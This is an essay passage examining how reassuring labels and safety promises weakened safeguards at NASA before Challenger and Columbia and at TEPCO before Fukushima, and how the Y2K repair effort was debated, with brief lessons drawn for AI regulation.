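NASA then had to fly often enough to justify calling the shuttle operational. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. But the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the programme, and that NASA could probably not have managed the 15 it had scheduled for 1986. The two crew simulators could train astronauts for 12 to 15 flights a year at most. In October 1985, managers at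 the Johnson Space Center in Houston calculated that they needed $285.3m for spare parts and other logistics, but budget cuts removed $83.3m of that. To prepare Challenger for its last flight, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles.

The Commission pointed out that an operational fleet needs more spare parts and regular maintenance than a test programme does. Airline flights are routine partly because airlines pay for both. If NASA had taken the word "operational" seriously, it would have spent more on some safeguards.

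### The silent safety programme

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had warned the night before the launch that cold weather could stop the rings from working. Company executives and managers at Marshall, which oversaw the boosters, rejected their calls for a delay.

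The Rogers Commission called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" because no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. The safety staff looked for hazards, worked out which parts could not be allowed to fail, and checked that hardware met its specifications. Nobody had thought to invite any of them to the discussion about the cold. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for this work throughout NASA, had a staff of 20. Two of them worked on the Shuttle, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth.

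After the Shuttle was declared operational, several safety offices lost staff or functions. Marshall's office shrank while the number of flights grew, and headquarters reorganised its safety staff and transferred some of them. The Commission wrote that the apparent reason was a belief that "routine" flights would need less safety work. It called this reasoning faulty because more flights meant more problems to track.

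This passage is the most direct link in either investigation between the word and the staff cuts, but the evidence for it is thin. "Apparent" signals that the Commission was making an inference. It quoted no manager who gave this reason for cutting staff, and it did not say how many posts were cut.

A change in the reporting rules is better documented. Until 1983, Marshall had to tell the Shuttle's programme managers at Johnson about every problem and trend affecting flight-critical hardware. In March 1983, eight months after Reagan's speech, those managers limited the requirement to problems with shared hardware and with the places where one centre's equipment met another's. Martin Raines, the safety director at Johnson, had proposed the change. In May 1986 he wrote that the old requirements were not productive for the "operational phase". This was after the accident, when he had a decision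 to defend, so it may not be exactly what he thought in 1983. Under the new rule, Marshall issued problem reports every month in 1984 and 1985 but sent none to the programme's management.

Those reports covered a period when O-ring problems were becoming more frequent. In the first nine flights, engineers had found damage or leaking gas at only one of the joints between booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, they found it on more than half of the flights. Nobody had assembled these figures at the time. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the Commission that once someone did, "the data just jumps off the page at you". The Commission suspected that a stronger leak test, meant to make sure the rings were seated, was blowing holes in the putty that shielded them from hot gas.

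The operational label could also end a safeguard without making anyone feel safer. A crew safety panel, which brought astronauts and engineers together to look for hazards, met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA had intended it to work only "during the design, development and flight test phases". The panel stopped functioning in 1980 and formally ceased to exist in 1981, so Reagan's speech cannot have ended it, but its terms would have excluded it from an operational programme. An AI rule that covers only experimental systems would have the same weakness, because officials could remove a system from its scope by reclassifying it.

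### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

The physicist Richard Feynman compared the risk estimates of NASA's working engineers and managers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. The engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. The managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

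At 24 flights a year, the engineers' figure implies a 21% chance of losing a shuttle each year, and the managers' figure implies about 0.02%. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not show which figure was right, because the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 still gives a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss. The loss of Columbia in 2003 was the second in 113 flights, a rate of about 1 in 57, so even the engineers' estimate was a little low.

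Estimates for the main engines alone differed in the same way. Engineers at Marshall gave a failure rate of 1 in 300, engineers at the company that built the engines gave 1 in 10,000, and managers again gave 1 in 100,000. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or that they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. Only sincere belief would be complacency on the managers' part, though assurances meant to secure funding could have made Congress and the public complacent.

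Feynman thought the worst consequence of the reassurance was that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the Shuttle "as if it had attained the safety of an ordinary airliner". A senator and a congressman had flown on earlier missions, and the teacher Christa McAuliffe died on Challenger. The reassurance exposed more people to the danger, whatever its effect on spending on safeguards.

### Accepting damage step by step

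The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that people gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. When a booster came back with a scorched ring, engineers investigated, decided that they understood the cause, calculated that the ring could survive worse, and recommended another flight. They then treated that amount of damage as within their experience. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and accepted that too.

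Vaughan argued that these people were following NASA's procedures and not knowingly gambling with astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. The Rogers Commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, it concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

Feynman shows how reasonable each step could sound. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, engineers had found that a ring failed only when they cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack. The rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

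Vaughan's explanation does not depend on a reassuring description. Engineers found the first eroded O-ring after the second flight, in November 1981, before anyone had called the Shuttle operational. Their confidence came from their own calculations and from each safe landing. If she is right, they would probably have accepted the damage even if Reagan had called the Shuttle experimental.

But the two explanations concern different people. Vaughan explains why those closest to the joint stopped being alarmed by it, while the "operational" label may help explain why so few people outside that group checked their reasoning. A safety office with enough staff, or a programme manager at Johnson who read Marshall's reports, might have asked why the damage was becoming more common.

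### After Challenger

NASA took 32 months to redesign the joint and fly again. It stopped describing the Shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is, and it set up a safety office at headquarters. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the office lacked the direct authority over safety across the agency that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Richard Truly, the NASA official in charge of space flight, said he didn't think "calling it operational fooled anybody within the program", but he regretted the signal it had sent to the public.

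NASA stopped calling the Shuttle operational, but the board found that managers still scheduled flights as if they could have a shuttle ready on or near any date they chose. The extra caution did not last long either. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA announced that it would cut the Shuttle's budget by 3% to 5% a year for five years. The board attributes the cuts to a perception that the agency had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and created a bloated safety programme.

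Another reassuring description came in March 1995, when a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". The committee advised NASA to supervise its contractors less closely, freeze the design, and "restructure and reduce" its safety, reliability and quality-assurance work "without reducing safety". Within two months, NASA's independent safety advisers objected that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA nevertheless followed much of the committee's advice and made a single company, United Space Alliance, responsible for most Shuttle operations, including many safety inspections that NASA employees had previously performed.

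The Shuttle's total workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Annual spending on upgrades fell from $247m in 1995 to $175m in 1999. By 2000, NASA had concluded that the staff cuts had gone too far, and it began to hire again. That year, a team reviewing the Shuttle's safety at NASA's request warned of "success-engendered safety optimism" and said that the Shuttle could not be thought of as operational in the usual sense.

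On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and managers had grown used to it, as their predecessors had grown used to scorched O-rings. This supports Vaughan, since people had again learned to accept a defect even though the agency had given up the word "operational". But the Kraft committee had revived the idea behind the word, so Columbia is not a clean test of what happens without that idea.

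### Cause or excuse

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes of the accident. It also listed years of tight budgets, shifting priorities and schedule pressure, and did not say how much each cause contributed.

Financial pressure seems to have come first in both decades. In the 1980s, the flight schedule came from promises NASA had made to get the Shuttle approved. Budget disputes had been delaying spare parts since the mid-1970s, and hiring freezes and transfers to the space station left the Shuttle with fewer skilled people. In the 1990s, the end of the Cold War removed NASA's best argument for a larger budget. In 1994, the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the space station had to come out of the human space flight budget, where the Shuttle was the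 only other large programme. The Shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. Its workforce had already fallen to 25,346 by 1995, too early for the Kraft committee to have had much effect.

The label "operational" was useful to people who wanted the money for something else. In 1983, NASA's administrator, James Beggs, said that "the Shuttle is now operational" when he was arguing for the space station. This argument could work even if he did not believe the Shuttle was safe, because NASA could ask for its next project once the Shuttle's development was finished. Some of the Shuttle's staff then moved to the space station project.

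The label "operational" does not seem to have been enough by itself to weaken a safeguard. Feynman found that the computer-software group, which was part of the same operational programme, still tested every change rigorously, with a separate team trying to find faults. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests, reasoning from the Shuttle's operational status that they were unnecessary so late in its history, but the tests had so far been kept.

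On this evidence, the word "operational" probably caused a small part of the loss of safeguards and helped to justify a larger part. NASA would have had to save money whatever it called the Shuttle, but a manager would find it harder to justify cutting inspections on a vehicle that everyone called experimental. The label seems to have influenced which savings looked harmless. The best example is the 1983 reporting change, which removed a safety check and which Raines defended by referring to the operational phase.

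More safety staff might not have saved Challenger. Engineers warned about the cold, and managers overruled them. The Commission thought an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident, but that assumes the managers would have listened to it.

### The programmes nobody investigated

Investigators studied the Shuttle so closely because 14 people died on it, and they looked for causes already knowing the outcome. Suppose that officials declare 1,000 new technologies routine, that 900 of the programmes then cut their safety staff while 100 do not, and that 2% of each group suffer a disaster. Investigators would examine 20 disasters and find recent safety cuts in 18 of them, so the cuts would seem to have caused the disasters even though they made no difference.

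The Shuttle's history shows how much a judgement can depend on the outcome. A 1994 review found that the early cuts had come mainly from greater efficiency, and another analysis that year called them a "healthy tightening up". Had Columbia landed safely, those judgements might still stand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which had far more evidence, wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safety. Adding other famous failures, such as Japan's belief in nuclear safety before Fukushima, does not solve this problem, because people also chose those examples because they ended badly.

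The Shuttle case shows that a reassuring label can spread through a large organisation even when its own engineers know the label is wrong, and that officials can cite the label when they remove a safeguard. This one case is not enough to estimate how often that happens or how often it does harm. For that, researchers would need a list of technologies that officials had declared routine, compiled without regard to what happened afterwards, and a record of what each programme then spent on safety.

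## Japan's belief in nuclear safety before Fukushima

NASA's managers cited the word "operational" when they removed safeguards from the Space Shuttle. In Japan, nuclear companies and regulators found it awkward to add safeguards because they had made such strong promises of safety to the public. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out nearly all electric power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Without power, operators could not cool the reactors. Fuel melted in three of the six, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

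A severe accident is one that goes beyond what a plant's designers prepared for and damages the reactor core. Before 2011, Japanese companies and officials assured the public that this would not happen in Japan, an assurance now known as the safety myth. Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks* reports that the government's investigation committee concluded that TEPCO and the government were themselves "bound by a myth of nuclear safety". Yukiya Amano, Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that Japan's plant operators had assumed such an accident was unthinkable, and that neither the regulators nor the government had challenged them.

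### From "we control the danger" to "it is safe"

According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the company's staff had a script for talking to the public, based on the idea that nuclear power is dangerous and therefore needs controlling. But TEPCO preferred not to disclose particular risks, so visitors heard only that the company had taken safety measures and the plants were safe. In 2001, the power companies set out to bring a million people to nuclear stations, and many employees from other departments helped explain nuclear power to them. After the accident, some of these employees said they regretted having told people it was absolutely safe.

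Regulators simplified the message too. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told the government's Investigation Committee that "absolutely safe" was a taboo phrase among officials, but that when people asked whether a plant was safe, the officials replied that of course it was (Investigation Committee, 2012, *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*).

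### Why a new safeguard looked like a confession

TEPCO's engineers assumed that saying a plant needed more protection against tsunamis would mean admitting it was already unsafe. Local communities and regulators might then demand more than the engineers thought reasonable, and the plant might have to close until the work was finished. Opponents could also use the admission in court. The Federation of Electric Power Companies, the industry's lobbying group, had followed a lawsuit that sought to cancel the Ikata nuclear plant's permit, and feared that new safety rules would help plaintiffs in such cases.

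Terasaka said regulators faced the same difficulty. When officials told local people that some risk remained, even supporters of nuclear power asked why the officials had left the problem unsolved. Atsuyuki Suzuki, a former chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), which set safety guidelines, said winning local approval for a reactor took at least ten years. If technology improved in the meantime, using the new technology could mean giving residents a different explanation from the first one.

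As a hypothetical example, suppose that watertight doors cost ¥1bn and would prevent an expected ¥3bn of accident losses. A company that cares only about money should install them. But if announcing the doors carries a 10% chance of a shutdown costing ¥100bn, the announcement adds an expected cost of ¥10bn, and the company would leave the doors out even if they were free. A public assurance can therefore block cheap safeguards as well as expensive ones. This differs from complacency because the company's managers may judge the danger correctly and still do nothing.

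TEPCO also describes complacency among its managers, who believed that the safety measures they had completed by 2002 were sufficient. The two problems probably reinforced each other, since people who stand to lose by admitting a danger have a reason to believe it is small.

### Voluntary measures against severe accidents

In 1992, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) asked power companies to prepare for severe accidents but left the measures voluntary. Between 1994 and 2002, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) added vents to relieve pressure around the reactors and arranged for neighbouring reactors to share emergency generators. These measures dealt with accidents that began inside the plant, such as a broken pipe. TEPCO's own reactor-safety staff expected earthquakes and other external events to have a greater impact, but the company took no notable measures against them.

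Some of the reasons had little to do with reassurance. In 1992, Japan had no established method for calculating the risk from earthquakes. Shunsuke Kondo, an engineer who chaired several of the official committees, told the government's committee that he had meant to include external events in the second round of ten-yearly plant reviews. Then, in 2002, NISA revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. Kondo recalled that officials became preoccupied with making regulation credible again, and NISA stopped evaluating the companies' risk calculations itself.

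In response to the scandal, TEPCO also wrote thick manuals and began to record and announce every defect, managing them all the same way regardless of severity. TEPCO later concluded that this had improved the quality of routine work but taken resources from the kind of safety improvement that might have prevented the accident. A company trying to regain public trust has reason to concentrate on failures the public can see rather than on a severe accident that has never happened.

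By 2010, regulators were moving to make severe-accident measures compulsory, and the Federation lobbied to slow them down. In November 2010, TEPCO's nuclear risk committee discussed a scenario called "severe accident that exceeds design guideline events". The danger in this scenario was that regulators might demand costly equipment and changes to existing reactors, and that the rules might revive a lawsuit. A company-wide risk committee accepted this in February 2011, a month before the tsunami. Neither committee drew up a scenario in which a severe accident happened. This is some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because TEPCO's managers recorded their fear of new rules before the disaster, rather than offering it as an explanation afterwards.

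### The 15.7-metre wave

TEPCO designed Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached on that coast in 1960. In 2002, it used a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to raise the figure to as much as 5.7 metres, and it moved some pumps higher. But in July of that year, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded a large tsunami.

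In 2008, TEPCO's staff calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres, while the main reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. Managers discussed the result in June and July, along with a sea wall that would cost tens of billions of yen. They decided they could not verify the estimate, and in June 2009 they commissioned the Society of Civil Engineers to review its assumptions. In August 2010, TEPCO set up a working group because the employee coordinating the issue feared waiting for the review would cause more delay. The group was still studying the problem when the tsunami came.

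TEPCO did not tell the public about the estimate, although an official whose job was to represent the community's point of view attended the discussions in June 2008. Its managers feared that an announcement would bring demands for perfect protection and force them to close the plant until they had provided it.

The promise of safety also limited which safeguards TEPCO considered. Its staff assumed that local people and regulators would accept only a measure that kept the sea out completely, so they considered a huge wall and neglected cheaper ways to limit the damage. A company that has ruled out an accident will find it hard to justify buying equipment that is useful only after one has begun. In 2006, a trainee at headquarters worked out how to protect one of the reactors against progressively higher waves. TEPCO later judged some of the ideas useful, but nobody had seriously evaluated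 them at the time.

### Backup power

NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, describes how NISA told the companies that they did not need to consider the possibility of a plant losing all its power, and then asked them to write the justification for this. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence.

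Japan had warnings from abroad. A flood cut power at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and a plant in Taiwan lost all power in 2001 when its emergency generators failed to start. TEPCO studied what had caused each accident but not what would happen if one of its own plants lost power. It said its reasons for being reluctant to learn from foreign accidents included expense, extra work, the threat to its permit and the possibility of a long shutdown.

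TEPCO did not make its battery rooms watertight, mainly because doing so would not help the reactors run for more hours a year. Cracks in a reactor's internal shroud could force a long shutdown, so the company would spend tens of billions of yen on them, even though it thought the work did little for safety. Engineers also struggled to get money for power links between Units 1 to 4 and Units 5 and 6. During the accident, a generator at Unit 6 kept working, and the fuel in Units 5 and 6 was not damaged. A link might have helped the other reactors, though the tsunami had also destroyed much of their wiring.

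After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. In 2011, workers at Fukushima had to improvise similar measures with fire engines and spare batteries. NAIIC thinks the American measures might have prevented the accident, while TEPCO claims only that they might have slowed it down. TEPCO's representatives had visited American plants without noticing the measures, and the American government did not publish details of the order at first. In this case, TEPCO seems to have failed to act more because it did not know about the measures than because it feared making an admission.

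### Evacuation drills

The NSC began to revise its disaster guidelines in 2006 to match new international standards. According to NAIIC, it worried that extra precautions would alarm residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe, and might turn them against a project to use plutonium fuel. The revision was unfinished when the accident happened. The government's national drills did not include a severe accident or a nuclear accident during a natural disaster.

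NAIIC later surveyed 21,000 evacuated households, and about half replied. Fewer than 15% of respondents had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster, and fewer than 10% remembered anyone telling them an accident was possible. When the government ordered the first evacuation within three kilometres of the plant, only about 20% of residents in the host town knew there had been an accident. About half of the respondents from the town of Namie first fled to places with high radiation.

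The delay to the guidelines is the clearest example of reassurance blocking a safeguard. An evacuation plan costs far less than a sea wall, and planners could write one without first agreeing on how high a future tsunami would be.

### Plants that survived

Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. It escaped serious damage largely because its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, had pressed for a high site because he took the region's ancient tsunamis seriously.

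At Tokai No. 2, the Japan Atomic Power Company had raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. The waterproofing was unfinished and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept running.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, NAIIC's chairman, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. The Onagawa and Tokai plants count against that explanation, because people in the same country and industry, under the same regulators, made better decisions about protecting their plants despite the safety myth.

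However, both companies could protect their plants without admitting as much as TEPCO would have had to. Tohoku Electric chose high ground before it built its plant, so it did not have to call an existing plant unsafe. At Tokai, the prefecture had already published the new estimate, so the company could present its wall as a response to that. TEPCO would have had to reveal its own estimate and explain a much larger gap between that estimate and the plant's design height. The gap at Fukushima was ten metres, while Tokai's wall needed to be only slightly higher, so expense may explain as much of the difference between the companies' actions as belief does.

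### Cost, capture and honest disagreement

Cost alone can explain some of TEPCO's decisions. The sea wall was very expensive, and TEPCO prioritized work that kept the reactors running over the battery rooms. But cost doesn't explain well why the NSC feared that new disaster guidelines would alarm residents.

NAIIC put more weight on regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who supervise it. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its staff often knew less than the companies did. Regulatory capture is hard to separate from the safety myth, because the regulators had also told the public that the plants were safe and would have been embarrassed by a rule that suggested otherwise.

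Scientists also disagreed about the tsunami risk. Several seismologists told the government's committee that they had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench, and they were divided over whether a smaller one could cause a large tsunami off Fukushima. The government's disaster council left that possibility out of its plans because its decisions created legal duties and it wanted firmer evidence. Even Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading seismologist who had argued that the danger was real, later withdrew part of his theory because the 2011 earthquake did not fit it.

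This makes TEPCO's doubts about the 15.7-metre figure more reasonable, but it does not justify leaving the plant without protection if those doubts proved wrong. TEPCO had calculated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a tsunami would exceed its design height, and it considered that risk acceptable. It later acknowledged that designers of nuclear plants generally ignored only events rarer than one in a million years. Watertight rooms and portable generators would have helped against many different waves, so TEPCO could have installed them without knowing which seismologists were right.

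TEPCO's account of its own motives calls for some caution, because fear of alarming people is a more sympathetic explanation than a desire to save money, and it places some of the blame on residents and regulators. But TEPCO also admitted to cutting costs, and NAIIC independently found the same fear of lawsuits and shutdowns.

### What the courts decided

NAIIC concluded that people could and should have foreseen and prevented the accident. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) reports that a separate independent commission also blamed human failings. Japanese courts have been more doubtful. In June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe evacuees damages. It reasoned that the real earthquake and tsunami were much larger than the 2008 study had assumed, so a sea wall based on that study would probably not have kept the water out. One of the four judges dissented,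 saying the authorities should also have required watertight buildings.

A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion in a shareholder lawsuit. It found that they could have foreseen a large tsunami and that watertight buildings might have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed this decision in June 2025, finding that the executives lacked reliable enough evidence to foresee such a tsunami. The Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of two former executives on criminal charges that March.

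These rulings weaken the claim that the 2008 estimate made the accident predictable. They do not show that TEPCO's preparations were adequate, because a court deciding guilt or liability needs more certainty than an engineer deciding whether to waterproof a room. Much of the judges' disagreement was about whether to consider only a sea wall or also the cheaper protections TEPCO had neglected.

### Could a promise about AI have the same effect?

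Promising that something is already safe can make people reluctant to add safeguards, because doing so could look like an admission that it wasn't safe. This happens only if they control or influence the decision to add safeguards and others can punish the admission, for instance by suing or by closing a plant. The problem is worse when old equipment stays in use for decades, because each improvement to a new model draws attention to what the old ones lack.

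Narayanan and Kapoor do not meet these conditions. They describe AI as controllable if people build safeguards, so a new safeguard is consistent with their forecast. They also have no AI product to withdraw or defend in court. An AI company that has told customers its system is safe is more like TEPCO, especially if injured people are suing it. A minister who has told parliament that existing laws are enough is in a similar position, because proposing a new law would mean admitting a mistake.

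Even so, this is less likely with software than with reactors, because software companies routinely publish security fixes and most customers regard them as normal maintenance. A company can also replace a chatbot within weeks. It has less freedom with an open-weight model, because it cannot recall downloaded copies, and adding a safeguard to the next version may draw attention to the danger of the old one.

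After Fukushima, Japan tried to make it easier for companies to admit risk. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the country's new regulator, says the law now requires it to assume that large natural disasters and terrorist attacks will occur, and makes severe-accident measures compulsory. Before 2011, regulators had no legal framework for applying new requirements to existing plants. When the law requires every plant to improve, installing new equipment is much weaker evidence that a company's old equipment was unsafe. An AI law could have the same effect by requiring regular safety updates from every developer, including those that have had no accidents.

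## The year 2000 computer problem

In Japan, nuclear companies promised safety and prepared too little. Before 1 January 2000, by contrast, governments in the English-speaking world warned that computers would misread the date and might stop payments, ground flights and cut off electricity. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and then very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

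### A two-digit date

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored only the last two digits of a year. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the programmers expected organisations to replace the software before this caused trouble. But much of it was still running in the 1990s. In 2000 it would read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Some programs would stop, while others would keep running and pass wrong results to other systems.

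People also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and hospital equipment. At first nobody knew which chips depended on the date.

### Spending, disclosure and a fixed deadline

*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a report for the US Department of Commerce, estimated that Americans would spend about $100bn on the year 2000 (Y2K) problem, or $365 per resident. The consultancy Gartner put the American total at $150bn to $225bn. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $200bn to $500bn. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, explains that organisations never agreed on how to count the cost. Many assumed a dollar for each line of code.

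The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pressed companies to tell investors about the problem. According to the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), 10% of annual reports from early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000", compared with 70% after SEC staff issued more specific guidance in January 1998. The SEC still found many of the disclosures too vague, and in August 1998 it told companies to state how ready they were, what the work would cost, what risks they faced and what they would do if systems failed.

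The SEC also told companies to judge how serious the problem was without counting their own efforts to avoid it. A company could not stay silent merely because it expected its repairs to work. This rule separated the size of the danger from confidence in the safeguards, whereas a forecast that AI will be ordinary combines the two.

Congress made it easier for companies to admit faults, which TEPCO had been afraid to do. A 1998 law limited the liability of companies that disclosed Y2K problems in good faith, and a 1999 law discouraged frivolous Y2K lawsuits.

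Work on the year 2000 problem had a deadline that nobody could postpone, whereas TEPCO could study its tsunami estimate for another year. A House subcommittee graded federal agencies on their progress. According to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, 21% of the main agencies' critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% were ready in December 1999.

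Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages cost US$1.1 trillion* reports that an analyst, Nick Gogerty, called American officials' optimism "potentially reckless" because it could lead people to disregard the risk. His own forecast of $1.1 trillion in damage was badly wrong. One of the officials testifying alongside him had said there was enough time to prepare, so the official was reassuring people while also asking them to do the work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* reports that estimated American spending on the problem fell only slightly, from $32bn in 1998 to $29bn in 1999, so if official optimism reduced the work, the reduction was small.

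### What failed

Computers failed in hundreds of places, but most of the failures were minor. The Pentagon lost the use of a satellite intelligence system and restored it fully on 3 January. A system that warns airports of dangerous changes in wind failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and a court in Bari, Italy, lost its 1999 data. The Senate committee also listed a failed boiler pump that left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat, and a fault that cut a Ukrainian nuclear plant's output by 45%. The committee could not verify every report or show that the date had caused each failure.

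Surveys suggested that about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures. None of the failures anywhere seriously disrupted a country.

### The case that the repairs worked

The Senate committee, which had heard testimony that the threat was real, concluded that the effort was justified and the money necessary. It thought the result was remarkable because the United States had a quarter of the world's computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes with support from the United Nations and the World Bank, believed that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs.

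John Koskinen, who led the American government's year 2000 programme, said that if people had done nothing more after early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". The economist John Quiggin (2005) quotes him in *The Y2K scare*.

On this reading, little went wrong because the warnings prompted people to fix the problem, just as a hydrologist's flood forecast can prompt a town to build a wall. But most people who give this account had run the programme or urged others to spend money on it.

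### The case that much of the money was wasted

Quiggin had mocked the scare in newspaper articles in 1999, so he too had a position to defend. He accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, and he favours vigorous work on the few systems that must never stop. He thinks organisations should have waited for faults to appear in all other systems and then fixed them, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

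He argues that organisations were already used to unreliable computers. Engineers design critical equipment to fail safely, so the gates at a level crossing drop shut when they lose power. Leap years must have produced many wrong dates since the 1960s, yet nobody had thought the results worth reporting. An embedded chip that depended critically on the date would also have failed whenever someone changed its battery.

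Quiggin thinks the events of 1999 should have settled the matter. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their software was already handling the new date. Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

That estimate is a little too confident. If critical failures were independent and the expected number in 1999 were three, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number in 2000 would then be five or six. The quiet year was good evidence against hundreds of critical failures but weaker evidence against a handful. Organisations had also repaired many systems by then.

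His strongest evidence comes from places that did much less to prepare. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Taskforce 2000, a quasi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries that had not prepared.

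Quiggin attributes the heavy spending to managers' incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if nothing happened, but might lose a lawsuit if a computer failed. A manager who repaired everything could claim credit if nothing failed, whether or not the repairs had mattered. This is close to the reverse of moral hazard, because managers feared blame for failures more than wasting other people's money.

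### How little did Italy do?

Italy's government concentrated on critical systems, as Quiggin recommends, though most campaigners thought even that work was inadequate. Italy's experience therefore supports a smaller programme rather than none.

Countries that started late could also repair more code for less money. In 1996, experts estimated that repairs to business software would cost $1 to $2 per line of code. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, automated tools later reduced this to a few cents per line. Late starters could also use other people's tests to see which equipment they could safely ignore.

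Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait too, if waiting had so little downside. If everyone had waited, nobody would have written the tools or done the tests. But this does not explain why countries such as Australia had to be among the first, unless they depended on computers too heavily to risk a delay.

The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others kept extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation. These stopgaps suggest that cheap preparations were often enough, which supports Quiggin's argument more than the committee's.

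Lower dependence on computers probably explains part of the difference in spending. But the Center's spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, still ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Such a large gap must have other causes, such as cheaper or less thorough repairs. Quiggin adds that countries with older computers should have suffered more, since old software was the most likely to use two-digit dates.

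Under-reporting makes the places that did little to prepare look better than they were. On an official website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found problems in many of them. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, says in the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures. But a government cannot hide a national blackout, and if a firm could fix a fault before its customers noticed, waiting for the fault to appear was probably good enough.

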